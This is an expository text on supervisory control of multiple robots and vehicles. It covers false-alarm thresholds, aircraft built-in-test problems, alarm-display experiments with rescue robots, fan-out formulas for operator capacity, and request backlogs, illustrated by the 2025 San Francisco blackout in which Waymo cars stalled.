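A low share of true alarms does not by itself mean that the threshold is wrong. Suppose a false call wastes two minutes of the operator's time, while leaving a real fault unattended costs as much as 200 minutes. Let q be the probability, given the readings, that a fault is present. Calling the operator saves 200q minutes on average and wastes 2(1 − q), so the call is worth making if

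q > 2 / (2 + 200)

or about 1 percent. An alarm with a 9 percent chance of being true easily meets that standard. If the machine can stop safely and an unattended fault costs only ten minutes, the required probability rises to 2/12, or about 17 percent, and the same alarm is no longer worth the interruption.

These costs determine where to put the threshold on a residual. The table gives the threshold with the lowest expected cost for a fault that shifts the residual by 4 standard deviations, assuming normally distributed noise and a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The test uses a single reading and checks only in the direction of the shift.

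| Cost of a missed fault, compared with a false call | Best threshold (standard deviations) | Faults detected | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3.3 | 75% | 0.04% | 63% |
| 100 times | 2.6 | 92% | 0.5% | 16% |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 98% | 2.3% | 4% |

Where a missed fault could kill someone, the best threshold may therefore be one at which nearly all alarms are false. But this calculation assumes that operators respond to every alarm in the same way, however many false ones came before it. If they start to ignore alarms, the low threshold loses much of its benefit. For example, operators who act on only half the alarms in the bottom row deal with 49 percent of the faults, while those who act on 95 percent of the alarms in the top row deal with 71 percent, even though the check itself detects fewer faults.

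### False alarms in military aircraft

Military aircraft have carried built-in tests (BIT) for decades, and some have had false-alarm problems on this scale. One is the V-22 Osprey, a US aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. Westervelt reports in *Fixing BIT on the V-22 Osprey* that its built-in tests had a false-alarm rate of 92 percent in its operational evaluation in 2000, when the requirement was less than 25 percent. Engineers who work on built-in tests generally use "false-alarm rate" for the share of alarms that are false, rather than the share of healthy checks that raise an alarm. If Westervelt uses it that way, only 8 percent of the V-22's alarms were true, close to the 9 percent in the example above.

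The V-22 exceeded its objectives for detecting and isolating faults even though most of its alarms were false. A specification therefore needs a limit on false alarms, however demanding its detection target. A review panel later called for faster work on the false alarms, with priority for the aircraft's software.

Other aircraft programmes have had similar trouble. Aviation Week's *False BIT alarms only spot on flawless C-17 RM&AE* reports on an evaluation of the reliability and ease of maintenance of the C-17, a large transport aircraft. Preliminary data showed that it failed only one of 12 key test areas, because its built-in tests gave false indications. A presentation on the F-35 fighter from the PHM Society (2009), an engineering society for fault prediction and diagnosis, lists eliminating false alarms among the reasons for the aircraft's health-monitoring system. This was a goal,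 so it doesn't show how many false alarms the F-35 later produced.

The presentation also names two related problems that the designers hoped to eliminate: faults that technicians cannot reproduce, and parts that pass their tests after removal. Both waste maintenance work, as do false alarms, according to Malcolm and Highland's *Analysis of Built-in-Test (BIT) False Alarm Conditions*. The two problems also make the false-alarm rate harder to measure. For example, a loose connector may fail only in the vibration and cold of flight and work in the hangar. If technicians record every fault they cannot reproduce as a false alarm, they will include some real faults in the count.

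### How operators adapt

After many false alarms, operators tend to respond more slowly to the next one, or finish what they are doing first. After missed faults, they tend to go back to checking machines that have reported nothing. Researchers often call the tendency to act on an alarm "compliance" and the tendency to leave a quiet machine alone "reliance".

It can be sensible for operators to respond more slowly to alarms and to check machines that haven't raised one. If 9 percent of alarms are true and a minute's delay does no serious harm, an operator loses little by finishing another task first. An operator who knows that the checks miss half of all failures should look at quiet machines now and then. But slow responses let real faults get worse, and extra checking takes up the time that supervision by exception was supposed to save.

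To separate the two effects, researchers have to vary the type of error as well as the number. Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011), in *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control Of Multiple Ground Robots*, gave operators four simulated military robots and a software assistant that recommended route changes. The assistant was prone either to false alarms or to misses, and was either 60 or 90 percent reliable. The operator's abilities may also matter. A later review of this and a related experiment reported that people with poor control of their attention tended to rely more on such aids, regardless of reliability.

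### Rescue robots with and without alarms

In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tested how alarms affect an operator who has other work to do. In two experiments, people with no experience of controlling robots searched a simulated office building for disaster victims. The robots followed preset paths by themselves. The operator's main task was to spot victims in small camera pictures and mark their positions on a map. When a robot failed, the operator had to select it and steer it by hand to the next point on its path, where it could continue alone.

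The earlier experiment, which Chien, Wang and colleagues first reported in *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams* (2011), used six robots. The researchers analysed results from 30 people, who spent 15 minutes with each of three displays. One had no alarms, so the operator had to notice from the map or the cameras that a robot had stopped. Another had a panel that listed every robot and showed yellow beside any that had failed. The third showed one alarm at a time, oldest first, and revealed the next only after the operator had repaired the robot or declared it dead.

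The times in the first three rows of the table are evidently totals across the robots, since they exceed the 900-second session length.

| Measure (seconds) | No alarms | All alarms | Oldest alarm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect failures | 1,210 | 933 | 1,120 |
| Delay before selecting a robot with a victim in view | 1,559 | 1,303 | 1,548 |
| Time robots went without attention | 1,629 | 1,741 | 1,887 |
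| Average time from selecting such a robot to marking the victim | 14.9 | 17.6 | 16.0 |

Operators detected failures 23 percent faster when they saw all the alarms than without alarms. They were also quicker to select a robot that had a victim in view, probably because they no longer had to search for stopped robots. Showing only the oldest alarm had much less effect. Operators with this display reached victims about as slowly as those who had no alarms, even though all the failures were equally hard to repair and the order of repairs should have made no difference.

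Although the alarms sped up detection, the researchers found no significant difference in the area covered, the number of victims found or the operators' ratings of their workload. One reason may be that the alarms saved only 277 seconds, about 5 percent of the 5,400 seconds of total robot time (six robots working for 15 minutes). An improvement of that size would be hard to detect among 30 people of varying skill.

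The alarms may also have left operators less aware of where a robot was and which way it faced. Operators with all the alarms took longer to mark a victim after selecting the robot, which Lewis and colleagues treat as a sign of this. The evidence is shaky because the overall comparison among the three displays was not significant, and the researchers' summary of both experiments reports the opposite difference.

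### Choosing which alarm comes first

When several robots need help, the order of repairs can greatly affect how much working time they lose. Suppose three robots fail at almost the same moment and need repairs of six, two and one minutes. If the operator repairs them in that order, they return to work after six, eight and nine minutes, losing 23 minutes in all. If the operator goes from the shortest repair to the longest, they return after one, three and nine minutes and lose only 13 minutes in all, though the operator still works for nine minutes.

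Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, treats the operator as a server and the failed robots as jobs. When jobs are equally important and their lengths are known, doing the shortest first gives the lowest average wait and completes more jobs before a deadline. However, a robot that needs a long repair may wait indefinitely if robots needing shorter repairs keep arriving.

The researchers tested the rule with eight robots and another 30 people. This time the robots could fail in four ways: getting stuck against an obstacle, showing a frozen camera picture, obeying commands two to three seconds late, or losing their position on the map. In a trial with ten people, the lost position took longest to deal with, and the stuck robot and frozen camera were quickest. Each of the 30 operators used three displays: one with all alarms, one with only the oldest, and one with only the alarm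 that needed the shortest repair.

If a display can direct a person's attention without any drawback, the shortest-repair display should have produced the best results. The operators who chose for themselves should have come next, provided they chose better than at random.

| Average per session | All alarms | Shortest repair only | Oldest alarm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures repaired | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
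| Victims in view but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False or duplicate victim marks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Distance travelled by the robots | 321 m | 310 m | 293 m |
| Time from selecting robots to marking victims | 389 s | 478 s | 583 s |

The shortest-repair display did somewhat better than the oldest-alarm display, but no better than showing all the alarms. Operators who saw them all repaired the most failures and marked victims fastest. They also missed the most victims and reported the most frustration, although overall workload did not differ significantly. The differences in distance could have been due to chance.

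Operators found about the same number of victims with each display, so if they missed more with all the alarms showing, more victims must have come into view. That would fit with robots that spent less time broken down. Showing all the alarms probably didn't make operators find fewer victims, but it didn't help them find more either. Lewis and colleagues suggest that choosing and repairing robots left operators with less attention for the cameras.

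The researchers have drawn different conclusions from this experiment. Chien, Lewis and colleagues first published it in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (2012) as evidence that a system can schedule an operator's attention effectively, because the shortest-repair display was never the worst on any measure. In a later account of both experiments, Lewis and colleagues conclude that the results fail to confirm this, because directing the operator's attention seemed to make it less efficient. The results are compatible with both views, since a dictated order can work about as well as a free choice but did not bring the improvement the theory predicts.

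### When the alarms miss half the failures

In both experiments, the alarms reported every failure. The group then tested alarms that missed some failures. *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) reported early results, and *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2018) gave a fuller analysis. The 2018 paper builds on some of the same results, so the two are not independent evidence.

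Forty-eight people each supervised six robots for 15 minutes. Each robot's path included ten victims and four failures. The researchers divided the operators into four groups. Two groups saw all the alarms, and the other two saw only the alarm for the failure that was quickest to repair. Within each pair, the alarms reported 90 percent of the failures for one group and 50 percent for the other. The researchers told the operators that the alarms were not perfectly reliable. If a robot failed without an alarm, it stayed out of action until the operator noticed.

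Operators repaired more failures when the alarms reported 90 percent of them, and their robots brought more victims into view. But operators with the less reliable alarms marked a larger share of the victims they could have seen. This effect appeared mainly among operators who saw all the alarms, and for them the difference between the two reliability levels just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

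The operators' choice of controls suggests that the missed failures made them less willing to assume a robot was working when there was no alarm. Among those who saw all the alarms, the group with the less reliable alarms selected robots through the camera pictures more often. The researchers also fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers unobserved states, such as attending to the cameras, from a sequence of clicks. After an operator returned a robot to automatic control, the estimated chance of turning to the cameras next was 30 percent with the less reliable alarms. With the more reliable ones, it was below 10 percent, the researchers' cutoff for including a step in their diagram.

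One would expect this pattern from operators who no longer assume that a quiet robot is healthy. It doesn't prove distrust, because operators with fewer alarms also had fewer interruptions and more time to look at the cameras. Chien and colleagues give this as one explanation for the higher share of victims marked. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to give both groups the same number of alarms but vary the number of missed failures. The researchers did not test false alarms, which they leave to future work.

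When the alarm was less reliable, operators marked a larger share of the victims who came into view, partly because robots spent more time stopped and fewer victims came into view. The larger share doesn't by itself show that the search improved, because in a real search failing to reach a victim is as bad as overlooking one. Operators also have to discover the unreported failures by watching the cameras, so using a less reliable alarm depends on having few enough robots to watch.

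The shortest-repair display gave similar results at both levels of reliability, and Chien and colleagues regard it as the steadier design. However, with only about 12 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Better fault detection increased the reported workload of operators who saw all the alarms at once. When the alarms reported 90 percent of failures, these operators gave the highest workload ratings of the four groups, and those who saw one alarm at a time gave the lowest. At 50 percent, ratings for the two displays were about equal.

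### Why a dictated order helps less than expected

The shortest-first rule assumes that the length of a job does not depend on the order of the jobs. But an operator who turns to a robot must first work out where it is and what has happened to it. An operator who chose the robot has already done some of this work, while one sent to it by the software has to start from nothing, so each repair takes a little longer than the theory assumes.

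In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) measured this delay in a different simulation. Operators had eight minutes to send robots into a building, collect as many tokens as possible and bring all the robots out. They scored a point for every token and lost one for every robot still inside. The researchers built a statistical model from an earlier experiment and used it to look for the best order of priorities in each minute. Choosing one of 24 orders for each of eight minutes gives about 110 billion possible schedules, so they used a search method that gradually improves a small set of candidates. The model predicted that operators with eight robots would score nearly three points more with the best schedule found.

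Twelve people then tried three versions of the controls with eight robots. In one they chose robots freely, in another the software highlighted the robots it recommended, and in the third they pressed a "next" button and the software chose for them. The automatic version was predicted to improve scores, but its average was the lowest of the three. The differences could easily be due to chance.

Operators took about 1.6 seconds longer with each robot when the software chose it than when they chose it themselves. An operator who turned to a robot 40 times in an eight-minute mission would lose more than a minute. When the researchers put the longer times into their model, its predictions matched the results. They had modeled the robots well, but had assumed that operators would work at the same speed when the software chose for them.

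The model also failed because the researchers had upgraded a computer between the two experiments, and the new mouse wheel was more sensitive. Operators had to find cities on a map to collect the tokens, and the new wheel cut the average search from 20 seconds to 15, which was enough to make the original prediction wrong. A fleet operator who schedules people's work with such a model would have to measure their working times again after every change to the controls.

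Crandall and colleagues conclude that a model should guide an operator's attention rather than dictate it. Eight of the 12 operators liked the highlighted recommendations best, and eight liked the automatic version least. Some found that the highlighting drew their attention to robots they would otherwise have missed. Operators chose a recommended robot about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when they saw no recommendations. The experiment didn't show that guidance raised the score, and the automatic version reduced the operators' reported mental workload. The case for guidance therefore rests mostly on the operators' preferences and the risk that the model is inaccurate.

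In the rescue experiments, by contrast, the people who could see all the alarms were the most frustrated. The difference may come from how strictly each system enforced its order. Crandall's automatic version didn't let operators choose a robot, while the rescue operators could always select one through its camera picture, and many seem to have done so. In the 2018 study, operators with the shortest-repair display used the alarm panel so little that the hidden Markov model had no separate state for it. Operators could partly ignore the order the researchers meant to impose, which is another reason it may have helped less than the theory predicts.

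A further analysis by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, tested whether a dictated order made operators jump between robots that were far apart and so have to learn new surroundings each time. With six robots, the average jump was about the same whether operators saw all the alarms or only the oldest. With eight, the average jump did not differ significantly among the three displays. Distance therefore does not explain the result, and the researchers regard the cause as unsolved.

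The theory also gives the best order for repairs but leaves out the operators' main task, which was to find victims. An operator who is about to mark a victim may do better to finish before answering an alarm, and software that uses only repair times cannot take that into account. The same would apply to anyone who supervises machines alongside other work.

A display can still show which calls matter most without imposing an order. Chien and colleagues' review describes an experiment in which car collision warnings grew stronger as the danger increased. With these graded warnings, drivers kept a larger safety margin, reacted inappropriately to fewer unnecessary warnings and trusted the system more. Deep Space 1's four tones were also graded by how soon the ground team needed to make contact.

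But more information does not always help. In another experiment that Chien and colleagues describe, operators of several uncrewed aircraft had a timeline that warned of coming conflicts in their schedule. A display with the timeline was no more useful than one without it unless the timeline also offered a solution. Other researchers tried a continuous sound that changed with the state of a task, much as Dekker and Woods wanted machines to show their effort continuously. The sound helped operators predict what would happen next in the task, but it could distract them from their other work.

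## Working out how many machines one person can supervise

Even with well-designed alarms, an operator can have too many machines to supervise. Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can supervise with acceptable performance. Researchers estimate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably without the operator's attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore one machine to acceptable performance.

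Take a warehouse robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. During those nine minutes the operator can help nine other robots, which makes ten with the first:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 9/1 + 1 = 10

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derive the formula in this way, by counting how many interactions fit into one neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up:

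attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time) = 1/10

An operator can supervise ten robots if each takes a tenth of the operator's time. If the operator has to steer a robot by hand, its neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is one.

A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood varied the speed of simulated robots searching a maze. Operators kept an average of 4.4 robots of one type moving at the lowest speed, but only 1.6 when the robots went five times as fast. Multiplying the number of robots by their speed shows that the slow team covered only about 55 percent as much ground per minute as the fast team.

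### Measuring the two times

Neglect time depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Crandall and colleagues measured it with 40 students who guided simulated robots through mazes. After a student finished with a robot, the software withheld it for 5 to 60 seconds and gave the student a second robot or some arithmetic. The researchers recorded how fast the neglected robot advanced towards its goal and how quickly it recovered when the student returned.

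After 30 seconds of neglect, robots that followed a series of map positions were still working at about 40 percent of capacity. Robots that the students steered with a joystick, or told only what to do at the next junction, were at or near zero. A designer who accepts 40 percent can therefore use a neglect time of 30 seconds for the first type of robot, but a higher minimum would shorten that time.

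The surroundings also matter, so times from a simulator may not hold for the real machine. The researchers repeated the test with a real robot in a condemned building, where eight students played Tetris between interactions. The robot often misjudged its position, so it did not always go where the map positions should have sent it. This time, junction-by-junction instructions gave better performance than map positions while the student was attending to the robot, but performance still fell faster under neglect.

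Interaction time is harder to measure because the operator spends most of it thinking. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and entering the commands. The first two take longer as the team grows, but the formula treats interaction time as fixed. If each robot adds three seconds to the one-minute interaction in the warehouse example, the fan-out falls from 10 to about 7.5. Olsen and Goodrich think the effort of understanding each robot's situation probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are.

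### Counting only the time a machine works

Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time without an operator. They put a robot in a random place, gave it a random goal and timed it until it arrived or stopped making progress. These times were consistently too long. Videos showed that operators redirected robots they saw heading for a dead end, and set nearer goals than necessary because they did not trust the robots to work out small problems.

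They therefore switched to activity time, which runs from an operator's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their version of the formula is

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

where

activity time = overlap × interaction time + neglect time

The overlap is the share of the interaction during which the machine keeps working. It is close to 1 for a car, which moves while the driver steers, and 0 for a factory robot that stands still while a technician sets it up. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

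fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + overlap

The warehouse example still gives 10 with full overlap, but it gives 9 with none. The operator supervises ten robots in both cases, but without overlap, one robot is always standing still. Olsen and Wood's version gives the number of working robots, which is more useful for machines that halt when they report a fault.

To test it, the researchers had groups of eight people race for cash prizes. Each person had 18 simulated robots and had to find ten targets in a maze. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion.

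| Type of robot | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Olsen and Wood could not observe interaction time, so they calculated it by dividing activity time by fan-out. The result was about the same for all three types of robot, as the formula predicts, since they all had the same controls. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because the number of active robots equals the rate of commands multiplied by how long each command keeps a robot going. Dividing activity time by fan-out therefore gives the average time between commands, whatever the operator was doing between them. The simulated robots also never crashed or broke down, so none of these interactions was a repair.

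### Waiting and regaining awareness

A machine that needs help often has to wait for it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added this waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

One extra minute per interaction cuts the warehouse example from 10 robots to 9/2 + 1, or 5.5.

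A machine may wait during an interaction, in a queue while the operator deals with others, or because the operator has lost track of the situation and does not realise that it needs attention. In a simulation of uncrewed aircraft, including these waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, and lost awareness was the main cause. Supervision by exception should shorten the first two kinds of wait, but lost awareness still lowered capacity by 36 percent. The same cut in the warehouse would leave 6.4 robots, which corresponds to a delay of 40 seconds per interaction.

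The corrected formula counts every minute a machine waits as a minute of the operator's time. That is right when the operator spends the minute working out where the machine is and what has happened to it. But while a machine waits in a queue, the operator is working on another one, and the formula already includes that work, so queueing takes no extra operator time. The operator could still supervise ten robots, but the robots would get less done while they queued, so the right limit depends on how much idle time the owner will accept.

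### From patrolling to answering calls

Without self-diagnosis, the operator has to keep checking every machine to find the ones that need help. If a check takes 15 seconds and each warehouse robot needs one every two and a half minutes, checking takes a tenth of the operator's time per robot, as much as helping it does. The fan-out then falls from ten to five. A robot that stops just after a check also stands idle until the next one.

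If the robots report their own faults reliably, the operator can stop patrolling and answer calls as they come in. The limit goes back up to ten, but only if the robots call one at a time, at regular intervals. Real calls sometimes coincide, so the table shows what happens when working periods and repair times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with means of nine minutes and one minute.

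| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before help begins | Robots working on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 minutes | 4.3 |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 minutes | 7.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 minutes | 8.8 |

With ten robots, the operator is free a sixth of the time, yet a robot that requests help waits two minutes on average. Going from ten robots to fifteen raises the average number working by only 1.3.

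*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the operator's workload for robots that practise four handling tasks and occasionally need a person's help. Based on timings of one robot on each task, it calculates that ten robots would keep an operator busy for 8.5 to 30.8 percent of the time. Putting the same timings into the basic formula would give very roughly 30 to 120 robots per person. The study did not run ten robots together, and the paper warns that averages put no limit on how many robots call for help at once or how long they wait.

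### What false alarms and missed faults do to the estimate

False alarms add to interaction time. Suppose each real call comes with one false call, which takes half a minute to dismiss while the robot stands still. The operator now spends 1.5 minutes on each robot for every nine minutes it works, and the fan-out drops from 10 to 7. Only 9 percent of calls from the alarm described earlier were true, or about ten false calls for each real one. At that rate, interaction time would rise to six minutes and the fan-out would fall to 9/6 + 1, or 2.5.

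*Experimenting False Alarm Demand for Human Robot Interactions in Humanoid Soccer Robots* (Elara, Wijesoma and colleagues, 2009) points out that the standard model omits false alarms, and proposes a measure of the extra demand they place on the operator. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) adds that demand to the formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise. This significantly lowered the predicted number in every case tested, with both real and simulated robots.

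Missed faults are more misleading, because they can inflate the estimate. If the warehouse robots fail to report half of their stops, and each unreported stop lasts 30 minutes before somebody notices, the average time between interactions rises from 9 minutes to 9 + 0.5 × 30 = 24 minutes. A manager who takes neglect time from the operator's log will conclude that one person can supervise 25 robots. But each robot works for only 9 of every 25 minutes, so the 25 robots do as much work as nine working continuously. Activity time avoids this error because it ends when the robot stops making progress, but someone has to measure it independently of the robot's reports.

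### How well the formulas predict

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) compared the fan-out predicted by four methods with the fan-out operators achieved. Twelve people supervised teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze, under the same rules as in Crandall's later scheduling experiment.

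The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off. Teams of six or eight brought out only about three more objects than teams of two, although some of the extra objects lay deeper in the maze. The larger teams also lost more robots (those still inside when time ran out) than teams of two or four. Crandall and Cummings put the best team size at four to six robots, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object.

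None of the four methods predicted this consistently. The basic formula gave a larger answer the more robots the operator had during the measurement, and it reached the right range only when the researchers took the times from teams of six or eight. This happened mainly because neglect time changed with team size. Operators with two robots had time to spare and kept adjusting the robots' routes, which cut the neglect periods short. Operators with eight mostly left a robot alone until it reached its goal. Interaction time differed by only 2.3 seconds between the smallest and largest teams.

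The formula that included waiting time gave more consistent estimates, but they were always too low. Counting active robots gave a reasonable estimate of about four from the eight-robot team, but not from smaller teams. The fourth method, which also used the robots' performance with and without attention, predicted three robots from most team sizes and five from one team size.

Neglect time thus reflects the operator's habits as well as the machine's ability. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the two with a model that uses both the time a robot can operate by itself and the time a person estimates that it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, called potential fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between ability and estimate grows. In the study, the new model predicted fan-out better than the two most common older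 models, both of which overestimated it.

In the warehouse example, misjudging how long a robot can work unattended is wasteful in either direction (this is a simplified illustration, not the researchers' equation). Suppose a robot can work unattended for nine minutes and each visit takes one minute. An operator who believes it can manage only four minutes will visit after four, which leaves time for only five robots. An operator who believes it can manage 14 minutes can get round 15 robots, but each stands still for five minutes before its next visit, so together they do the work of nine.

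The finding that the older models overestimate seems to conflict with the results of Crandall and Cummings, whose predictions were often too low. The difference may come from how neglect time was measured. Olsen and Wood found that a robot tested by itself appears to need less attention than operators give it. The robot will appear to need more if its operator has little else to do.

*Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports another study, in a new test setting, that again found the new model more accurate. Perkins's dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), reports the same result across three experiments and concludes that more autonomy does not by itself let one person supervise more machines. The operator's pattern of attention has to match what the machines can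 do. Perkins developed the model he was testing, so an independent replication would be valuable.

For machines that diagnose themselves, this suggests that a credible alarm helps more than a longer neglect time, because the operator no longer has to guess when to look. If the alarms often miss faults, the operator has to guess again, and the fan-out falls even though the machines can run alone for as long as before.

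### Mixed teams and machines that depend on one another

The basic formula assumes that the machines are alike, have a steady need for help and work independently. Crandall and colleagues relax the first assumption with a test for mixed teams, which are feasible if each machine's neglect time is at least as long as the total interaction time of all the others.

A team might have five robots that each run for an hour and then need six minutes of help, and a sixth that runs for ten minutes and then needs one. The six robots would occupy the operator for only about 55 percent of the time, but the team fails the test because helping the first five in a row takes 30 minutes, longer than the sixth can run alone. The operator could instead return to the sixth robot between the longer jobs. The test is therefore cautious, and failing it is a reason to look at the order of work before removing a machine.

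Dependence between machines is a bigger problem, because an operator who helps one of two robots carrying a load together may also have to realign the other. Coordination demand is the share of a machine's neglect time that the operator must spend on the machines it works with. If helping one of the warehouse robots takes a minute and realigning its partner takes two, the coordination demand is 2/9, or 22 percent. Each call then takes three minutes, and the fan-out drops from 10 to 4. If two robots push a box and the operator has to steer both by hand, neither can be left alone, so the coordination demand is 100 percent and the formula no longer applies.

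Machines can also get in each other's way. In Olsen and Wood's early trials, all the robots started in one corner of the maze, and fan-out was low because the corner was too crowded for many of them to move. The researchers had to spread the robots around the edge of the maze before they could measure the operator's limit rather than the limit set by crowding.

Sometimes dependence helps the operator. Crandall and colleagues used times from 13 people to predict how fast 24 others would find nine goals with three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex ones, operators with the less autonomous robots finished much faster than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so these operators placed the robots in different areas and ignored each one until a goal appeared nearby.

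Operators can also save time by giving one command to several machines, as *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes for military swarms. If a one-minute command serves five warehouse robots, the operator can manage ten groups, or 50 robots. But Perkins found that commanding machines in groups makes it harder to observe and direct any one of them. A broken robot still needs individual help, and the operator is less likely to notice it in a group if it doesn't send an alert.

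### Using the estimate

The formula works best as an upper bound for ruling out plans that could never succeed. If a machine needs a minute of help after every nine minutes of work, no display or training will let one person look after 30 of them properly. To get a realistic bound, the planner should time the machines in the conditions they will meet, measure interaction times with operators who have just been busy with something else, and include false alarms. If the formula gives ten, then ten machines are too many for one person when calls come at random and delays are harmful.

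Only a test with operators can show how far the practical number falls below the bound. The most direct method is to add machines until the team's performance stops improving. Olsen and Wood warn that this is slow, because each team size needs many trials and a realistic task can take from 20 minutes to several hours. Their shortcut, which needs only one set of trials, is to give an operator too many machines and count the active ones. But that count would not have shown the most important result in Crandall and Cummings's maze, where the larger teams kept collecting objects while losing more robots.

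People also differ in skill, and *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* stresses the need to separate the effect of team size from that of individual performance. Testing each operator with several team sizes, in varying order, largely does this. The trials should include failures that need repair, because any operator will look more capable if the robots never break down.

A crew needs its own trial, because a planner cannot work out its capacity by multiplying the number of machines one operator can supervise by the number of operators. In an experiment described in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found signs that operators who coordinate may have spare capacity that they lack when working alone. They also found that the task and the surroundings can limit what a crew achieves.

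## Preparing for many calls at once

One outside event, such as a power cut or an earthquake, can make hundreds of machines call for help within minutes, and an enemy can cause such a surge on purpose. Estimates of how many machines one person can supervise usually assume that calls are independent, so they don't account for these surges. A crew that copes easily with average demand may fall far behind during one.

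### How a backlog forms

Suppose ten remote assistants answer requests from a fleet of driverless cars, and each request takes about 30 seconds. Together they can handle 1,200 requests an hour. Normal demand is 600 an hour, so they are busy half the time. If requests and handling times vary randomly, only about one request in 28 has to wait for a free assistant.

Then the traffic lights fail across a district, and demand rises to 2,400 requests an hour for 20 minutes. In that time 800 requests arrive and the assistants answer 400.

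backlog = (2,400 − 1,200) × 20/60 = 400 requests

When demand returns to normal, the assistants can answer only 600 more requests an hour than they receive.

time to clear the backlog = 400 / (1,200 − 600) = 2/3 hour, or 40 minutes

A car that requests help just as the surge ends waits 20 minutes for an answer. Yet over an eight-hour shift that includes the surge, demand averages 675 requests an hour, or 56 percent of capacity, so a manager who looks only at the shift average will think the crew has plenty of spare time.

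Request counts from ordinary days do little to predict such a surge. If the cars request help independently, the crew receives about 200 requests in 20 minutes, and the number rarely differs from that by more than 30 or 40. Independent requests would practically never reach 800, so a planner has to consider which events could affect many cars at once.

Waiting cars can also add to the backlog by blocking other cars, which then ask for help too. In the example, 400 cars are waiting when the surge ends. If each causes one more request every 40 minutes on average, the extra 600 requests an hour take up all the assistants' spare capacity, and the backlog doesn't shrink. If they cause requests more often, the backlog keeps growing even though the original event is over. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that robotaxis have blocked one another in this way, and that poor handling of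 requests can cause worse delays than the staff shortage alone.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis in the city, which it had designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns.

Sometimes a car also sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it could go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post published three days later, explains that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requests came in a short time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

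The timeline below combines the account Waymo (2026) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service, and the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals fail |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
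| About 15:00 | Waymo begins recalling cars because of power cuts at its own facilities; city dispatchers begin calling its hotline |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers call the hotline about a car blocking a fire crew |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
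| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

The figure of "over 1500" for the blackout counts stoppages, not cars. Waymo's filing reports 1,593 stoppages involving at most 829 cars, the number that entered the affected area between noon and 23:00. That is nearly two stoppages per car on average, and a Waymo spokesperson confirmed to The Voice of San Francisco that some cars stopped more than once. However, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a later city hearing.

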